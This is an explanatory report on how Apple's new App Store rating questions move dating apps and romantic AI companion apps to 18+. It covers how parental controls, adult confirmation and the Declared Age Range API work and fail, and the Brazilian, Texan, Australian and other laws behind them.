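For the dating app, the declaration about dating determines the rating everywhere. In Brazil, chat alone would give A12, and location sharing would raise that to A16, but the dating declaration overrides both.

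### Shared Location and Brazil's official ratings

Shared Location covers both approximate and exact positions, whether they are shared once or continuously. A dating app that tells users someone is two kilometres away probably has to declare it. Apple's definition requires sharing with "another person or group", so a weather app that uses the phone's location without showing it to anybody doesn't have to declare it, and a companion app whose chatbot knows the user's city presumably doesn't either.

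Outside Brazil, the declaration has little or no effect on ratings, but the information may still be useful. Сизов points out that location sharing raises obvious privacy concerns, especially if users don't know an app is doing it.

In Brazil, developers who think A16 or A18 is too high can apply directly to the Ministry of Justice and Public Security for an official rating. If the ministry issues one, Apple verifies it before displaying it in the Brazilian store in place of the rating calculated from the developer's answers. Apple says that an app with location sharing designed for parents and children, like the family app above, might qualify for a lower rating, for example. Its notice doesn't cover what evidence the ministry wants or how long a decision takes.

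Apple doesn't limit this route to location apps, so developers of dating or companion apps could try it too. Approval would probably be harder to get, since Apple says Brazilian rules require A18 for these features. Even with approval, the app would still be 18+ in most other countries.

South Korea has a comparable route through its Game Rating and Administration Committee. A developer with an official rating enters the committee's classification number in App Store Connect, selects the rating and submits a new version of the app. Since the summer of 2026, Apple has accepted any of the four Korean ratings this way, so a dating-simulation game could, in principle, show 12+ or 15+ in South Korea and 18+ elsewhere.

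### Ratings on older devices

Devices running operating systems older than version 26, such as iOS 18, still use the old scale. Apple's table for that scale has no entry for dating, romantic companions or shared location. Crosley noticed in July that it had no entry for social media either.

It is therefore unclear what rating these devices will show for a romantic companion. Apple may treat the new declaration as 17+, the highest rating on the old scale, without having added it to the table. Otherwise, the rating will depend on the other answers, and infrequent or mild sexual content gives only 12+. In that case, the companion app from the first example would be rated 18+ on an up-to-date iPhone and 12+ on one that still runs iOS 18.

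After saving their answers, developers can check the app's rating for older operating systems in App Store Connect. If it is 12+, manually overriding the app's rating to 18+ might raise it, but Apple doesn't explain how that override converts to the older scale, which stops at 17+.

### Accepting 18+, removing romance or splitting the app

A company whose app offers a romantic AI companion can accept the 18+ rating, remove romance for all users, or publish two apps. Accepting the rating takes the least work and has almost no downside if the customers are already adults.

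Accepting the 18+ rating is harder for a company with teenage users, because the rating applies to the whole app, including any tutor or friend characters they came for. The company may also have to ask their parents for consent again. Apple's *Design safe and age‑appropriate experiences for your apps and games* explains that, where the law requires it, a developer can detect that an app's rating has changed on a user's device and request new consent from a parent.

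If the company removes romance for everyone, the rating depends on the next strictest answer. For example, a friendly companion that gives wellness advice and infrequently touches on mature themes would be rated 9+ on the general scale, A12 in Brazil and 12+ in South Korea and Vietnam. The company would keep its teenage audience but disappoint adults who pay for a romantic partner. Those adults are probably most of the business for some companion apps.

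The developer also has to remove the romantic mode from the app. Apple bans hidden and dormant features, so just switching it off before review would be risky. The character has to keep refusing romance in ordinary use, too.

A company can keep both adult and teenage users by splitting its app in two, since each app has its own questionnaire and rating. An 18+ app could offer romantic partners while a separate app offered study partners and friends to teenagers. The company would have to maintain both apps and take them through review, and users who turned 18 would have to switch apps, perhaps losing a character they had talked to for years. Reviewers might also object under the spam section of Apple's guidelines if the two apps differed only in one setting.

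The best choice depends mainly on who pays for the app. A dedicated girlfriend or boyfriend app has little to sell without romance and should accept the 18+ rating. A general chatbot or game with romance as a minor feature has more to gain from removing it. Splitting the app is the most expensive of the three options, so it seems worthwhile only for a company with many teenage and many adult users.

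### Why an age limit inside the app doesn't lower the rating

A company might prefer to keep a single app and let only adults reach its romantic characters. Apple accommodates a similar arrangement for social media. 9to5Mac's *Apple adds social media questions to App Store Connect age rating questionnaire* (2026) reported that if a developer declares that an app's social features are disabled for users under 13, the app stays out of the Social Media category in Apple's parental time limits for those children. The developer's other answers determine the app's rating.

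When Crosley examined the rules in July, Apple's general table still listed the restricted version of social media at 13+, which contradicted Apple's announcement that the rating could be lower. The current table no longer lists it. A recipe app with a public comment feed, which PPC Land says might count as social media, could therefore go from 13+ to 4+ on the general scale by keeping younger children out of the feed.

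Developers have to do a fair amount of work to qualify. Besides checking ages through the Declared Age Range API, they must deliver only age-appropriate user content. Crosley found several difficulties with the age check:

- In places where sharing an age range is voluntary, users can decline. The developer then has to choose between locking out adults who value their privacy and letting in children who refused to answer.
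- Apple stores the age range, so a child who turns 13 may continue to appear younger until the anniversary of the original declaration.
- The API works on iPhones, iPads and Macs but not on Apple Watch, Apple TV or Vision Pro.

Limiting romance to users 18 and over would take much the same work, but it wouldn't lower the rating, because the form has no answer for such a limit. If the companion app from the first example instead removed romance for everyone and had no other sexual content, its rating could fall to 9+ or even 4+.

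Apple's rating system therefore gives companies a strong reason to remove romance completely but no reason to hide it from minors. This is probably good for apps aimed at teenagers, because a character that is never romantic protects them better than a romantic one behind an age check that might fail. It is worse for apps aimed at adults, because an 18+ rating doesn't stop every teenager from downloading them, and those who do will meet no second barrier if the developer decided one wasn't worth building.

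Reasonable arguments support Apple's approach. The Declared Age Range API often relies on an age that the user or a parent entered, which may be false. A 13+ label on an app with a locked romantic mode could also mislead parents, who would have to trust that the lock works.

But Apple accepts declared ages elsewhere. Its guidelines allow creator apps, which host videos, articles or small games made by their users, to contain material above the app's own rating. These apps must mark that material and limit access by "verified or declared age". It is hard to see why a declared age should be enough for a creator's video but not for a romantic chatbot, unless Apple considers the chatbot more harmful, which it hasn't argued.

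Companies may still want an age limit to comply with the law or reduce the risk of lawsuits. They can declare it on the form under age assurance, and parents will see it on the store page, but the rating will remain 18+.

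## How an 18+ rating stops a download, and where it fails

An 18+ rating stops a download only if a parent has set a lower limit on the user's account or local law requires Apple to confirm that the user is an adult.

Take the romantic companion from the worked example, whose rating goes from 13+ to 18+. Four people try to download it:

| User | What stands in the way | Can the download go ahead? |
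|---|---|---|
| 15-year-old with a Child Account and a 13+ limit | The limit | In most countries, if a parent makes an exception |
| 15-year-old whose account has an adult birthday | Nothing in most countries | Yes, except where Apple confirms adulthood |
| Adult in Australia who hasn't confirmed their age | Adult confirmation | Yes, after confirming once |
| Minor in Texas with an account created since 4 June 2026 | Ask to Buy, which nobody can turn off | Probably, if a parent approves |

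### A 15-year-old with a Child Account

A Child Account is an Apple Account for a minor, linked to a parent's account through Family Sharing. In most countries only children under 13 must have one, though parents can set one up for anyone under 18. But Apple requires one for under-15s in France, for under-16s in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Poland and Singapore, and for under-18s in Brazil and Texas. A 15-year-old in Berlin therefore needs a parent's help to open an account, while one in London or Sydney doesn't.

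A Child Account comes with App Store restrictions and web filtering suited to the child's age, according to Apple's (2026) preview of the parental controls in iOS 27. If the limit is 13+ and the child tries to download the companion app, the child sees a message that content restrictions are on and a parent has to give permission. The child can then request an app exception, which would let them install this one app despite its rating.

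The request reaches the parent in the Messages app. According to Apple's *Manage your child's access to apps and app requests*, the parent can open the app's store page from there, read the details behind its age rating, and approve or decline. If the parent doesn't answer within 24 hours, the request expires and the child has to send another. In October the store page might have listed only "infrequent" sexual content, but it should now list Dating and Relationships too.

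A parent can later block any app they have allowed, using the list iOS 27 keeps for each child under Screen Time. The blocked app stays on the child's Home Screen, dimmed, but won't open.

Ask to Buy is a separate control that covers every new app and every in-app purchase, even if the app is free and rated 4+. Apple turns it on by default for children under 13 in most countries, so the parent of a 15-year-old usually has to switch it on. If the parent has raised the rating limit to 18+ and never turned on Ask to Buy, the Child Account won't stop the teenager from downloading an 18+ app in most countries.

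Ask to Buy doesn't send the parent a request when a child redownloads one of their own earlier purchases, installs an update or uses a redemption code, according to Apple's *Approve what your child can purchase and download with Ask to Buy*.

### Whether a parent can approve an 18+ app

In most countries, a parent can apparently let a child download an 18+ app. Apple says parents can make exceptions for any app above the child's limit, and it doesn't exclude 18+ apps. This fits with treating ratings as advice to parents, but a parent who approves requests without reading them could let a child install an app that Apple considers suitable only for adults.

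It is less clear whether a parent can approve an 18+ download where Apple has to confirm that the user is an adult. Apple says users in Singapore must confirm that they are 18 or older to download an 18+ app, and it mentions no alternative for a child whose parent agrees. In South Korea, Apple may ask a child to verify their age even after a parent has approved the request. Pickr's *Apple set to restrict apps by age in Australia* raised the possibility that a parent's permission wouldn't be enough in Australia either. Apple also warns in its general guidance that some actions may be unavailable until the user turns 18, so the block will probably hold in these countries even if a parent agrees to the download.

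A 15-year-old may have given a true birthday but have an account that isn't linked to a parent. In Australia or Singapore, Apple should refuse the download because the user can't confirm that they are an adult. In a country without such a check, the teenager may be able to install the companion app without lying about anything. There is no parent to set a limit or receive a request, and Apple's guides to its parental controls don't describe any other block on 18+ apps for these teenagers.

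### A 15-year-old with an adult birthday

Apple takes a user's age from the birthday that the user or a parent entered on the account. If a child claimed to be an adult when opening the account, Apple treats the child as an adult until something contradicts the claim. A parent may also have entered a false date, for instance to avoid setting up Family Sharing. In most of the world, a 15-year-old whose account has an adult's birthday can download an 18+ companion app as easily as an adult can.

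In Australia, the same teenager would have to pass adult confirmation, Apple's check that an account holder is at least 18. Apple may look first at information it already has, such as a credit card on file or the age of the account. Account age is unlikely to help the teenager. One British reader of 9to5Mac couldn't confirm with an account about fourteen and a half years old, and a 15-year-old is very unlikely to have owned one longer. An account that a parent opened long ago and later handed down might be old enough to pass.

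Using a parent's credit card is a more plausible way for a teenager to get past the age check. Apple requires the card to belong to the user, but doesn't explain on its support page how it checks this if a parent's card is already on the account. A teenager might also try scanning a parent's driving licence. Apple says it uses the image partly to prevent fraud and sends some scans for additional review, but it doesn't describe what would make a scan suspicious.

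Using a VPN shouldn't get around the age check, because it makes a phone appear to be in another country without changing the country of the Apple Account. The rules follow the account's country or region, according to *iOS 27.2 adds selfie age check for Apple Accounts* (2026) from VPNLab, a site that reviews VPN services. By the same logic, an account registered in a country without the requirement should face no check, wherever its owner is.

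### An unconfirmed adult in Australia

An adult in Australia who tries to download the companion app must first confirm their age. Apple may also ask earlier, when the user creates an account, updates the phone's software or tries to change certain safety settings. People who skip the prompt can keep using the phone, but they can't download 18+ apps or change those settings (Caruana, 2026, *iOS 27.2 lets you confirm you're an adult with a selfie*). Apple also turns on its web filter and Communication Safety, which blurs nude images, for adults who haven't confirmed their age.

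The user may not have to do anything if the information already on the account is sufficient. Otherwise there are three ways to confirm in Australia:

- **Credit card:** The card must belong to the user. Apple doesn't accept debit cards or gift cards.
- **Identity document:** The user scans a passport, driving licence or government-issued ID.
- **Selfie:** Since iOS 27.2, which Apple released on 26 October 2026, the user can turn their head right, left, up and down in front of the camera while software estimates their age.

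According to Apple's *If you're asked to confirm that you're an adult*, the company doesn't store a credit card used to confirm age unless the user also adds it as a payment method. Apple and its service providers keep the image of an identity document "for a short period of time" and then delete it. Age-estimation models analyze the selfie both on the phone and on Apple's servers. Apple says nobody, including its own staff, can see the images during the analysis, and that it deletes them once it has confirmed the user's age.

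Users have to take Apple's word that the selfies are inaccessible and deleted. The anoni.net community's *Selfie-based age estimation for adult confirmation in iOS 27.2* (2026) found no independent report verifying either claim. It also cites two leaks elsewhere. A contractor handling age checks for the chat service Discord leaked about 70,000 identity documents, and the age-verification company Persona leaked a database of selfies. Apple's method looks safer than sending a passport to an unfamiliar company, but someone who wants a romantic chatbot may be especially reluctant to show their face or identity documents.

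Australians have to confirm their age only once. The result stays with the account, and the user can see it in Settings under Personal Information. People who use a Mac, Apple Watch, Apple TV or Vision Pro may need to use an iPhone or iPad to confirm, because some methods work only on those two devices.

### Where Apple asks for confirmation

Apple began blocking 18+ downloads in February, more than six months before Australia's 9 September deadline, according to ACS's *Apple begins App Store age checks in Australia*. At the time, Apple said only that it would use "reasonable methods" to confirm ages.

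Apple's current list has six places. It still lacked Brazil in mid-October, although the block there had begun in February, and Apple had added it by the end of the month. This is how the requirements differ:

| Place | What requires confirmation | Selfie option | Special rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 18+ downloads and some safety settings | Yes | None |
| Brazil | 18+ downloads | Yes | Apple always shares the user's age range when a developer requests it to comply with local law |
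| Singapore | 18+ downloads | Yes | None |
| UK | Some safety settings and probably 18+ downloads | Yes | Apple also accepts certain proof-of-age cards |
| South Korea | Mature content from Apple's services | No | The user must be 19 and verify again every year |
| Texas | Certain services, features and account actions, probably including 18+ downloads | No | The rules apply to accounts created since 4 June 2026 |

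The UK entry is uncertain because Apple's guidance is inconsistent. The only restriction Apple mentions on its UK page is that people who haven't confirmed they're adults can't change safety settings. On its general page, which applies to anyone who gets the prompt, Apple says they also can't download 18+ apps. 9to5Mac described the UK check as a condition for continued access to every app in the store, which supports the view that the download restriction applies there too.

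In South Korea, the user instead enters their name as it appears on their mobile phone contract, their birth date, carrier, number, gender and nationality, then types in a code sent to that number. To get past this check, a teenager would need an adult's details and access to that adult's phone, and would need both again a year later, when the check is repeated.

Texas is the only US state on the list. In Utah and Louisiana, according to Help Net Security's description of Apple's February 2026 plans, Apple would instead share new account holders' age categories with developers who requested them. Japan, Taiwan, Hong Kong, mainland China and all European Union countries are also missing from the list. In these unlisted places, only parental controls can stop a minor from downloading an 18+ app.

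### What went wrong in the UK

Apple introduced adult confirmation in the UK with iOS 26.4 in spring 2026, and some adults couldn't pass it. 9to5Mac's *Apple age verification failing for some* collected complaints from Reddit and Apple's support forums. Part of the problem was confusion over what counted as proof. Many people didn't realise that Apple wouldn't accept a debit card, and British banks don't have to label their cards as debit or credit. Others tried to scan a passport, the most obvious proof of age for somebody who doesn't drive, but Apple didn't accept passports in the UK.

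Some driving licence scans also seemed to do nothing, though a few worked after the user waited about ten seconds on each side of the card. Restarting the phone helped some people. Others had a rejected credit card accepted after adding it to Apple Wallet.

Older people without the right documents had no such workaround. The 9to5Mac reader with the fourteen-year-old account was just over 60 and had neither a credit card nor a photo driving licence, but had held a debit card from the same bank for almost 40 years. *How can I verify my age on iPhone without a credit card* (2026) is a thread on Apple's support forum. A 69-year-old there had the same problem, and another poster asked on behalf of a 78-year-old mother. The top-ranked reply told them to skip the check for now and accept that some features might not work.

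These complaints come only from people who had trouble, so they don't show how common the failures were. The 9to5Mac writer's own confirmation went through automatically. Apple soon added proof-of-age cards such as CitizenCard and the Young Scot card, and by July it also accepted passports. The selfie option, which arrived in October, should help most because it requires no document. A 60-year-old is also easy for software to classify as over 18.

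### A minor in Texas

Apple requires anyone under 18 who has created an account in Texas since 4 June 2026 to belong to a Family Sharing group. It turns on Ask to Buy for them, and parents can't turn it off. A 17-year-old in Houston with a new account therefore needs a parent's approval to download a calculator app as well as a romantic companion app. Apple mentions no ban on parents approving 18+ apps, so a parent's consent is probably enough to download one.

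The parent can withdraw that consent later. Apple then stops the app from opening on the child's device, according to PPC Land's *Apple activates Texas SB 2420 age rules for App Store*. The developer has to decide what happens to the child's account and data, which for a companion app could include months of intimate conversations. Apple notifies the developer of the withdrawal by sending a message to the developer's server. Crosley points out in *The Consent Lifecycle* that the developer of a free app that has never sold anything may have had no reason to set up a server for such messages.

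Texas also deals best with apps that children already have, because developers there must ask parents for consent again after a significant change, such as a higher age rating. If a 15-year-old's parents approved the companion app when it was rated 13+, the developer should have to ask them again when the rating rises to 18+.

None of this applies to minors in Texas with older accounts. According to a December 2025 reply in the developer forum thread *Declared Age Range*, the change wouldn't affect existing accounts, whether adults' or children's. A 14-year-old who already had an account when the rules took effect may therefore keep the old settings until adulthood. A teenager who opens a new account with an adult birthday doesn't get Ask to Buy either, but has to confirm that they are 18 before using the features Apple restricts.

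### What the app can find out about its user

Apple's check ends when the download starts. To find out whether the person using the app is an adult, a developer can request the user's age range through the Declared Age Range API.

The developer sets up to three age boundaries. Boundaries at 13, 15 and 18, for example, sort users into four groups: under 13, 13 to 14, 15 to 17, and 18 or over. A romantic companion app needs only one boundary, at 18. The phone then returns either an age range or a notice that the user declined to share one. According to PPC Land's *Declared age range*, the range has a lower and an upper bound, and one of them is empty for people below the lowest boundary or above the highest. With a single boundary at 18, an adult's range has no upper bound and a minor's has no lower bound.

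The reply also shows whether the user or a parent entered the age. Since iOS 26.2, it has also been able to show that Apple checked a payment method or government ID. From iOS 26.5, either check returns the same value, "confirmed", which doesn't reveal the method. For a companion app, "18 or over, entered by the user" is no better evidence of age than a tick box, so a cautious developer could admit users with a confirmed age and ask the others for more proof.

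Apple's *Age Range for Apps & Privacy* describes three settings, available in most countries. With Always, the phone shares the user's age range with any app that requests it, and with Never, it doesn't share the range at all. Ask First, the default for adults and for teenagers outside a family group, lets the user decide app by app. A parent chooses the setting for a child in a family group. The 15-year-old with the false birthday can choose Always, and the phone will report an adult's age range.

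Under the rule, users in Brazil and Texas can't refuse to share their age range. But a developer testing an app wrote in the thread *Age assurance in Texas* that some Texas users could decline in the prompt or in Settings, even though the API marked sharing as compulsory for them. It isn't clear whether this was a bug or a misunderstanding about which accounts the rule covers. In the thread *Declared Age Range*, another developer could find no documentation on how the API treats Texas accounts created before June 2026, and planned to treat anyone who declined as of unknown age.

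Developers also can't rule out that a parent has set the wrong age. Apple warns that parental controls and family settings may affect how accurate and available the information is. The API doesn't exist on iPhones with software older than iOS 26, where the companion app may still show a 12+ rating.

Developers in Australia, Brazil and Singapore may have to confirm independently that their users are adults, even though Apple also checks ages there, according to MacRumors' *Apple Now Blocks 18+ App Downloads in Australia, Brazil, and Singapore* (2026). A separate check also has a practical use, because Apple confirms an account holder's age once, and someone else may be using the chatbot six months later.

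### Apps already installed and shared devices

Apple's adult confirmation applies when someone downloads or buys an app. It doesn't remove the companion app from the device of a teenager who installed it in September, when it was rated 13+. In places with rules like those in Texas, Apple or the developer asks the parents again. Elsewhere, parents may not be told. Ask to Buy doesn't help, because updates and repeat downloads of the child's own apps need no approval. Apple doesn't explain in its guides whether a child's existing rating limit also blocks an installed app whose rating rises above it. The safest course for a parent is therefore to check the list of allowed apps in January and block anything unsuitable by hand.

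Sharing a device or an account defeats the checks more completely. If a child uses a parent's iPad, Apple and any app that requests the age range will treat the child as a confirmed adult. If the parent already has a companion app, the child doesn't need to download anything. Apple tells parents to give each child a separate account, but that doesn't help a family with only one tablet.

An 18-year-old can also confirm their own age honestly and then hand the phone to a 15-year-old sibling. No check at download can prevent this, and a developer would have to verify the user's age again during use to notice it.

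### The same chatbot on the web or on Android

An App Store rating applies only to the app. Character.AI, for example, also works in a web browser, where Apple doesn't check users' ages, so a 15-year-old whose parents refuse an exception can still try the website.

iOS 27 gives parents a partial remedy in Ask to Browse, which lets them require permission for each new website in Safari. Apple's web filter limits adult websites, but a companion service that presents itself as a place to chat with characters might not count as one. Neither control covers a school laptop, a friend's phone or a Windows computer.

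A website can also rely on Apple's age check. VPNLab reports that Pornhub, which had withdrawn from Australia, has reopened its full site there only to iPhone users whose age Apple has confirmed. Companion services could do the same, but so far their only reasons to do so are the law and their own caution.

In the European Union, a teenager might also get a companion app from another marketplace. But Apple doesn't currently require users there to confirm they're adults, so a teenager without parental limits wouldn't face an age check in the App Store either.

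Google's Play Store for Android appears to have looser rules for romantic chatbots, because it asks developers a narrower question about dating than Apple does. An AI girlfriend app doesn't obviously help anyone find a date, so its developer could probably answer no. The rating then depends on the app's other content. The same service could therefore be rated for adults on an iPhone and for teenagers on an Android phone, as has happened with Character.AI.

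Google's counterpart to the Declared Age Range API is called Play Age Signals. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Countdown to Jan. 1, 2026*, a law firm's note to developers, described it as a response to the same American state laws, and it was still in beta at the time. It can help a developer treat minors differently inside the app. A company could use both APIs to help keep minors away from romantic characters on iPhones and Android phones, but it doesn't have to use Google's unless a law applies.

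### How many minors get through

No one seems to have published a count of how many minors download 18+ apps from the App Store despite Apple's checks. Apple hasn't released figures on false birthdays, scans of other people's documents or the accuracy of its selfie check. In early November, the anoni.net community looked for the age-estimation model's name and error rate and found neither.

The selfie check will let some minors through, because age estimation makes errors near the boundary, where a 17-year-old can look the same as an 18-year-old. A stricter threshold would admit fewer minors but reject more young adults, who could use a card or an ID instead. Apple hasn't said where it set the threshold.

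Apple lets users try again after a failed selfie, which could make the errors matter more. If the software wrongly accepted a particular 16-year-old in a hypothetical 5% of attempts, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real attempts aren't independent because they use the same face, so the true figure would probably be lower, though better light, make-up or a different expression might raise it. A limit on attempts would reduce the risk, but Apple's published instructions don't mention one.

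The survey of American teenagers that Rauh and colleagues cite measures use of AI companions, which isn't evidence that the teenagers got past an age check. Most of the United States had no age check at download. Far more minors therefore probably get in through false birthdays and missing parental limits than through errors in the selfie software, which Apple uses in only four countries.

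## The laws behind the rating and the duties it does not meet

Apple's 18+ rating is a company rule, but some laws determine which age rating an app must show, and others require app stores to check users' ages. Other laws regulate companion chatbots directly, and a correct rating does not excuse an app from complying with them.

| Law or bill | What it regulates | Who must comply | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
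|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil's Law 15,211 | Ratings, age checks and chatbots | Online services minors are likely to use, including app stores | 10% of the group's Brazilian revenue, up to R$50 million per violation; a court can also suspend or ban the service | In force since March 2026 |
| Texas SB 2420 | Store age checks | App stores and developers | $10,000 per violation | Enforceable during an appeal |
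| Utah SB 142 | Store age checks | App stores and developers | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher | Enforcement delayed, as of August |
| Louisiana HB 570 | Store age checks | App stores and developers | $10,000 per violation | Delayed until 2027 |
| California AB 1043 | Age signals | Operating system makers, app stores and developers | $7,500 per affected child | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
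| Australia's age-restricted material codes | Store age checks and chatbots | App stores, AI companion services and others | A$49.5 million | In force |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Companies that operate them | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's AI companion law | Companion chatbots | Companies that operate them | $15,000 per day | In force since 5 November 2025 |
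| Federal GUARD Act | AI chatbots, with a ban on companions for minors | Chatbot companies | $100,000 per violation | Introduced in October 2025; apparently not law |

The American entries describe the laws as passed and the GUARD Act as introduced. Later amendments may have changed details.

### Brazil's rating rules

Brazil is the only country whose rules Apple cited for the new descriptors. Its child-protection statute for digital services, Law 15,211 of September 2025, is usually called ECA Digital, or the Digital Statute for Children and Adolescents in the English translation from the Ministry of Human Rights and Citizenship (2025). The law covers online services aimed at minors and others that minors are likely to use.

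Brazil's app ratings date from 2015, before the statute, and at first covered only sex and nudity, violence and drugs, according to Folhapress's *Oito redes redefiniram idades* (2026). On 15 October 2025 the justice minister, Ricardo Lewandowski, signed an order adding "digital interactivity", the news site Itabira Online reported. The justice ministry's rating handbook, *Guia Prático de Audiovisual, Aplicativos e RPG* (Ministério da Justiça e Segurança Pública, 2025), now has separate criteria for interactivity in every age band up to 18. Brazil had therefore begun to rate apps on what people can do in them about a year before Apple asked developers about dating.

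App developers rate their own products, and the ministry monitors the ratings and can change them. In March 2026 it raised the ratings of eight social apps at once. Quora went from 12 to 18, TikTok and Kwai from 14 to 16, and LinkedIn, Pinterest and Snapchat from 12 to 16. WhatsApp and Messenger went from 12 to 14.

An official rating can be stricter than the one Apple calculates. Apple's table rates messaging between users A12, while the ministry rates WhatsApp 14. A developer who asks the ministry to lower an A16 or A18 rating can't assume it will agree.

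A decree that President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed in March 2026 adds detail to the statute. Article 12 of the Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 12.880, de 18 de março de 2026* (2026) requires an app's rating to reflect the risks of messaging between users, loot boxes, small in-app payments, manipulative design and features that encourage compulsive use. The digital rights group Data Privacy Brasil (2026) points out that this extends ratings beyond content to how a service is built.

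Apple says "local regulations" require an A18 rating for Dating and Relationships, but it doesn't name the provision. Article 12 doesn't mention dating or romantic chatbots, so the requirement probably comes from the ministry's detailed rating criteria.

The ministry's handbook describes ratings as information for parents and says the ministry can't prohibit a work or order cuts, so an A18 rating is not by itself a ban. At the cinema, a Brazilian aged 16 or 17 can see a film rated 18 if a parent is present or gives written permission.

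The decree is stricter about online services, but it also separates what is inappropriate for minors from what is prohibited to them. Companies offering inappropriate services must follow the rating policy, build in safety by default and give parents tools to block access. Those offering prohibited services must verify ages and keep minors out. A service counts as prohibited only if a specific law bars minors from it. The decree's list begins with weapons, alcohol and tobacco.

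A dating app or a mildly romantic chatbot looks more like an inappropriate service than a prohibited one. If so, Apple may be going further than the decree requires by blocking 18+ downloads for users in Brazil whose age is unconfirmed. But the statute behind the decree requires companies to take effective measures to keep minors away from inappropriate services, and a company that could be fined up to R$50 million has good reason to choose the stricter reading.

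### How far Brazil explains the worldwide rule

Apple's notice shows that Brazil matters, but it doesn't say that Brazil is the reason for an 18+ rating in other countries.

Shared Location is the best evidence that Apple wrote the new questions with Brazil in mind. Of the regions in Apple's tables, declaring it raises an app's minimum rating only in Brazil. Brazil's rule is a simpler explanation for making every developer in the world answer, though Apple might have wanted the label for parents anyway. Apple introduced Dating and Relationships in the same notice, and it is the only other feature for which Apple cites a Brazilian requirement there.

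Shared Location also shows that Brazil didn't force the worldwide 18+ rating. Apple applies the stricter Brazilian ratings for location sharing and social media only in Brazil, and it could have done the same with the adult rating for dating apps and romantic companions.

An adult rating does the big dating services almost no harm, which may be one reason Apple made this decision. Apple may also have expected other governments to follow Brazil, or wanted an answer to American politicians such as Senator Ossoff. It hasn't confirmed any of these explanations.

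Apple attributes Vietnam's rating scale to Article 38 of Decree 147, Australia's special tiers to guidelines for classifying computer games, and some of its Korean ratings to the national game rating committee. It doesn't say that any of these requires an adult rating for dating or romance.

### Texas SB 2420 and the courts

SB 2420, the Texas App Store Accountability Act, requires app stores to verify the age of people who open accounts. Stores must also get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app or makes an in-app purchase. Developers must say which of four age groups their apps suit: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*). Apple's 13+, 16+ and 18+ ratings start at the same ages as the top three groups, so an 18+ companion app belongs in the adult group.

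The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. In October 2025 the technology trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association and the advocacy group Students Engaged in Advancing Texas filed separate lawsuits to stop it, both on free speech grounds. In December a federal judge in Austin, Robert Pitman, found that the law probably violated the First Amendment and blocked it. Apple then paused its plans for Texas but left its new tools available for developers to test.

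On 28 May 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, suspended Pitman's order. Law360's *5th Circ. Unblocks Texas App Age-Check Law During Appeal* reports that the court thought Texas would probably show that Pitman was wrong. Apple began applying the law to new accounts on 4 June.

The trade group asked the Supreme Court to block the law, arguing that it was unconstitutional and too burdensome for the group's members, according to Law360's *Tech Group Urges High Court To Block Texas App Store Law*. On 6 July Justice Samuel Alito refused the plaintiffs' requests in two one-sentence orders, according to ABC13 Houston's *Supreme Court won't block Texas from enforcing a law requiring age verification* (2026). The orders gave no reasons, so they reveal little about how the court would rule on the law itself.

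The Fifth Circuit heard the appeal in New Orleans on 4 August and doesn't appear to have ruled since. This autumn it decided that all its judges will rehear a case on a different Texas law, which requires companies to filter content for underage users, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Will Review Texas Content-Filtering Law Ruling*. A three-judge panel had partly upheld a block on that law in July. The outcome could influence how the judges approach SB 2420, but it won't decide whether Apple has to check ages in Texas.

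If the Fifth Circuit sides with Pitman, Apple will probably pause its Texas checks again, as it did last December. The companion app would still be rated 18+, but a teenager in Texas without a parental limit could download it as easily as a teenager in most other states.

### Other laws on app stores

Utah passed the first of these American laws in March 2025, and Louisiana followed a few months later. Like the Texas law, both require age checks by the app store and a parent's consent for minors. Neither was being enforced by late summer 2026. Sellers (2026), in *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks*, reported that Louisiana had delayed its law until 2027 and that a lawsuit had delayed enforcement in Utah. The Fifth Circuit's decision would bind courts in Louisiana but not in Utah, where judges could still find it persuasive.

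California chose a lighter method in AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. From 1 January 2027, whoever sets up a new device must enter the user's age or date of birth. The operating system then tells apps whether the user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or an adult. Users don't have to show identification, and parents don't have to approve each download. But developers must request this age signal, and the law treats those who receive it as knowing the user's age range. This matters for companion apps because some of their duties begin when the company knows a user is a minor.

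Australia's codes tie age checks to the rating more closely than any of the American laws do. The codes, which the online safety regulator eSafety registered in 2025, require app stores to check that users are adults before they download an 18+ app. An Australian can therefore download a weather app without proving their age. Singapore also has an app store code that aims to keep minors away from adult apps.

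Brazil's law also requires app stores and operating system makers to establish users' ages and send apps an age signal. Data Privacy Brasil (2026) explains in a separate report that ticking a box, entering a birthday or claiming to be over 18 isn't enough to meet the law's protective duties. Apple's usual reliance on the birthday in the account therefore wouldn't have been enough in Brazil. The country's data protection agency, ANPD, is responsible for setting the methods and timetable.

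US Senator Mike Lee and Representative John James introduced a federal App Store Accountability Act in May 2025. It would extend the basic Texas model nationwide. Sellers still described the federal store bills as proposals in August 2026.

### Who should check ages

Texas argues that parents should decide which contracts their children enter. Attorney General Ken Paxton said the law lets parents "review the commercial transactions" that app stores and developers propose to their children, according to MediaPost's *Texas Urges Court To Uphold Law Restricting App Downloads* (2026). A download usually involves accepting terms of use, and often a subscription and the collection of personal data, so a 15-year-old who subscribes to a romantic companion is making a transaction as well as reading content.

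Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, also wants app stores to check ages. It has argued since 2023 that parents should be able to approve downloads in one place. Snap and X joined it in welcoming Utah's law. The practical case for this is fairly strong, because Apple already has the child's account, the link to the parent and a way to send the parent a request. A small company that makes AI companions has none of these. But Meta also has an interest in laws like Utah's, since they shift much of the cost and legal risk of checking ages from social media companies to Apple and Google.

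Apple's main objection is about privacy. When it announced its plans for Texas in 2025, Apple complained that the law would require people to give sensitive personal information to download any app, even one for weather or sports scores. Tim Cook has urged lawmakers to rely instead on the age parents enter when they create a child's account. Sellers adds that Apple is also acting out of self-interest, because it doesn't want legal responsibility for verifying ages, obtaining consent or making sure that developers follow the rules.

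The privacy objection is much stronger against the Texas law than against the Australian codes. Texas requires a check before anyone with a new account can download anything. In Australia, only people who want an adult app have to be checked, and the age rating identifies those apps. By moving romantic companions to 18+, Apple makes this narrower kind of check more useful, but more adults will have to be checked.

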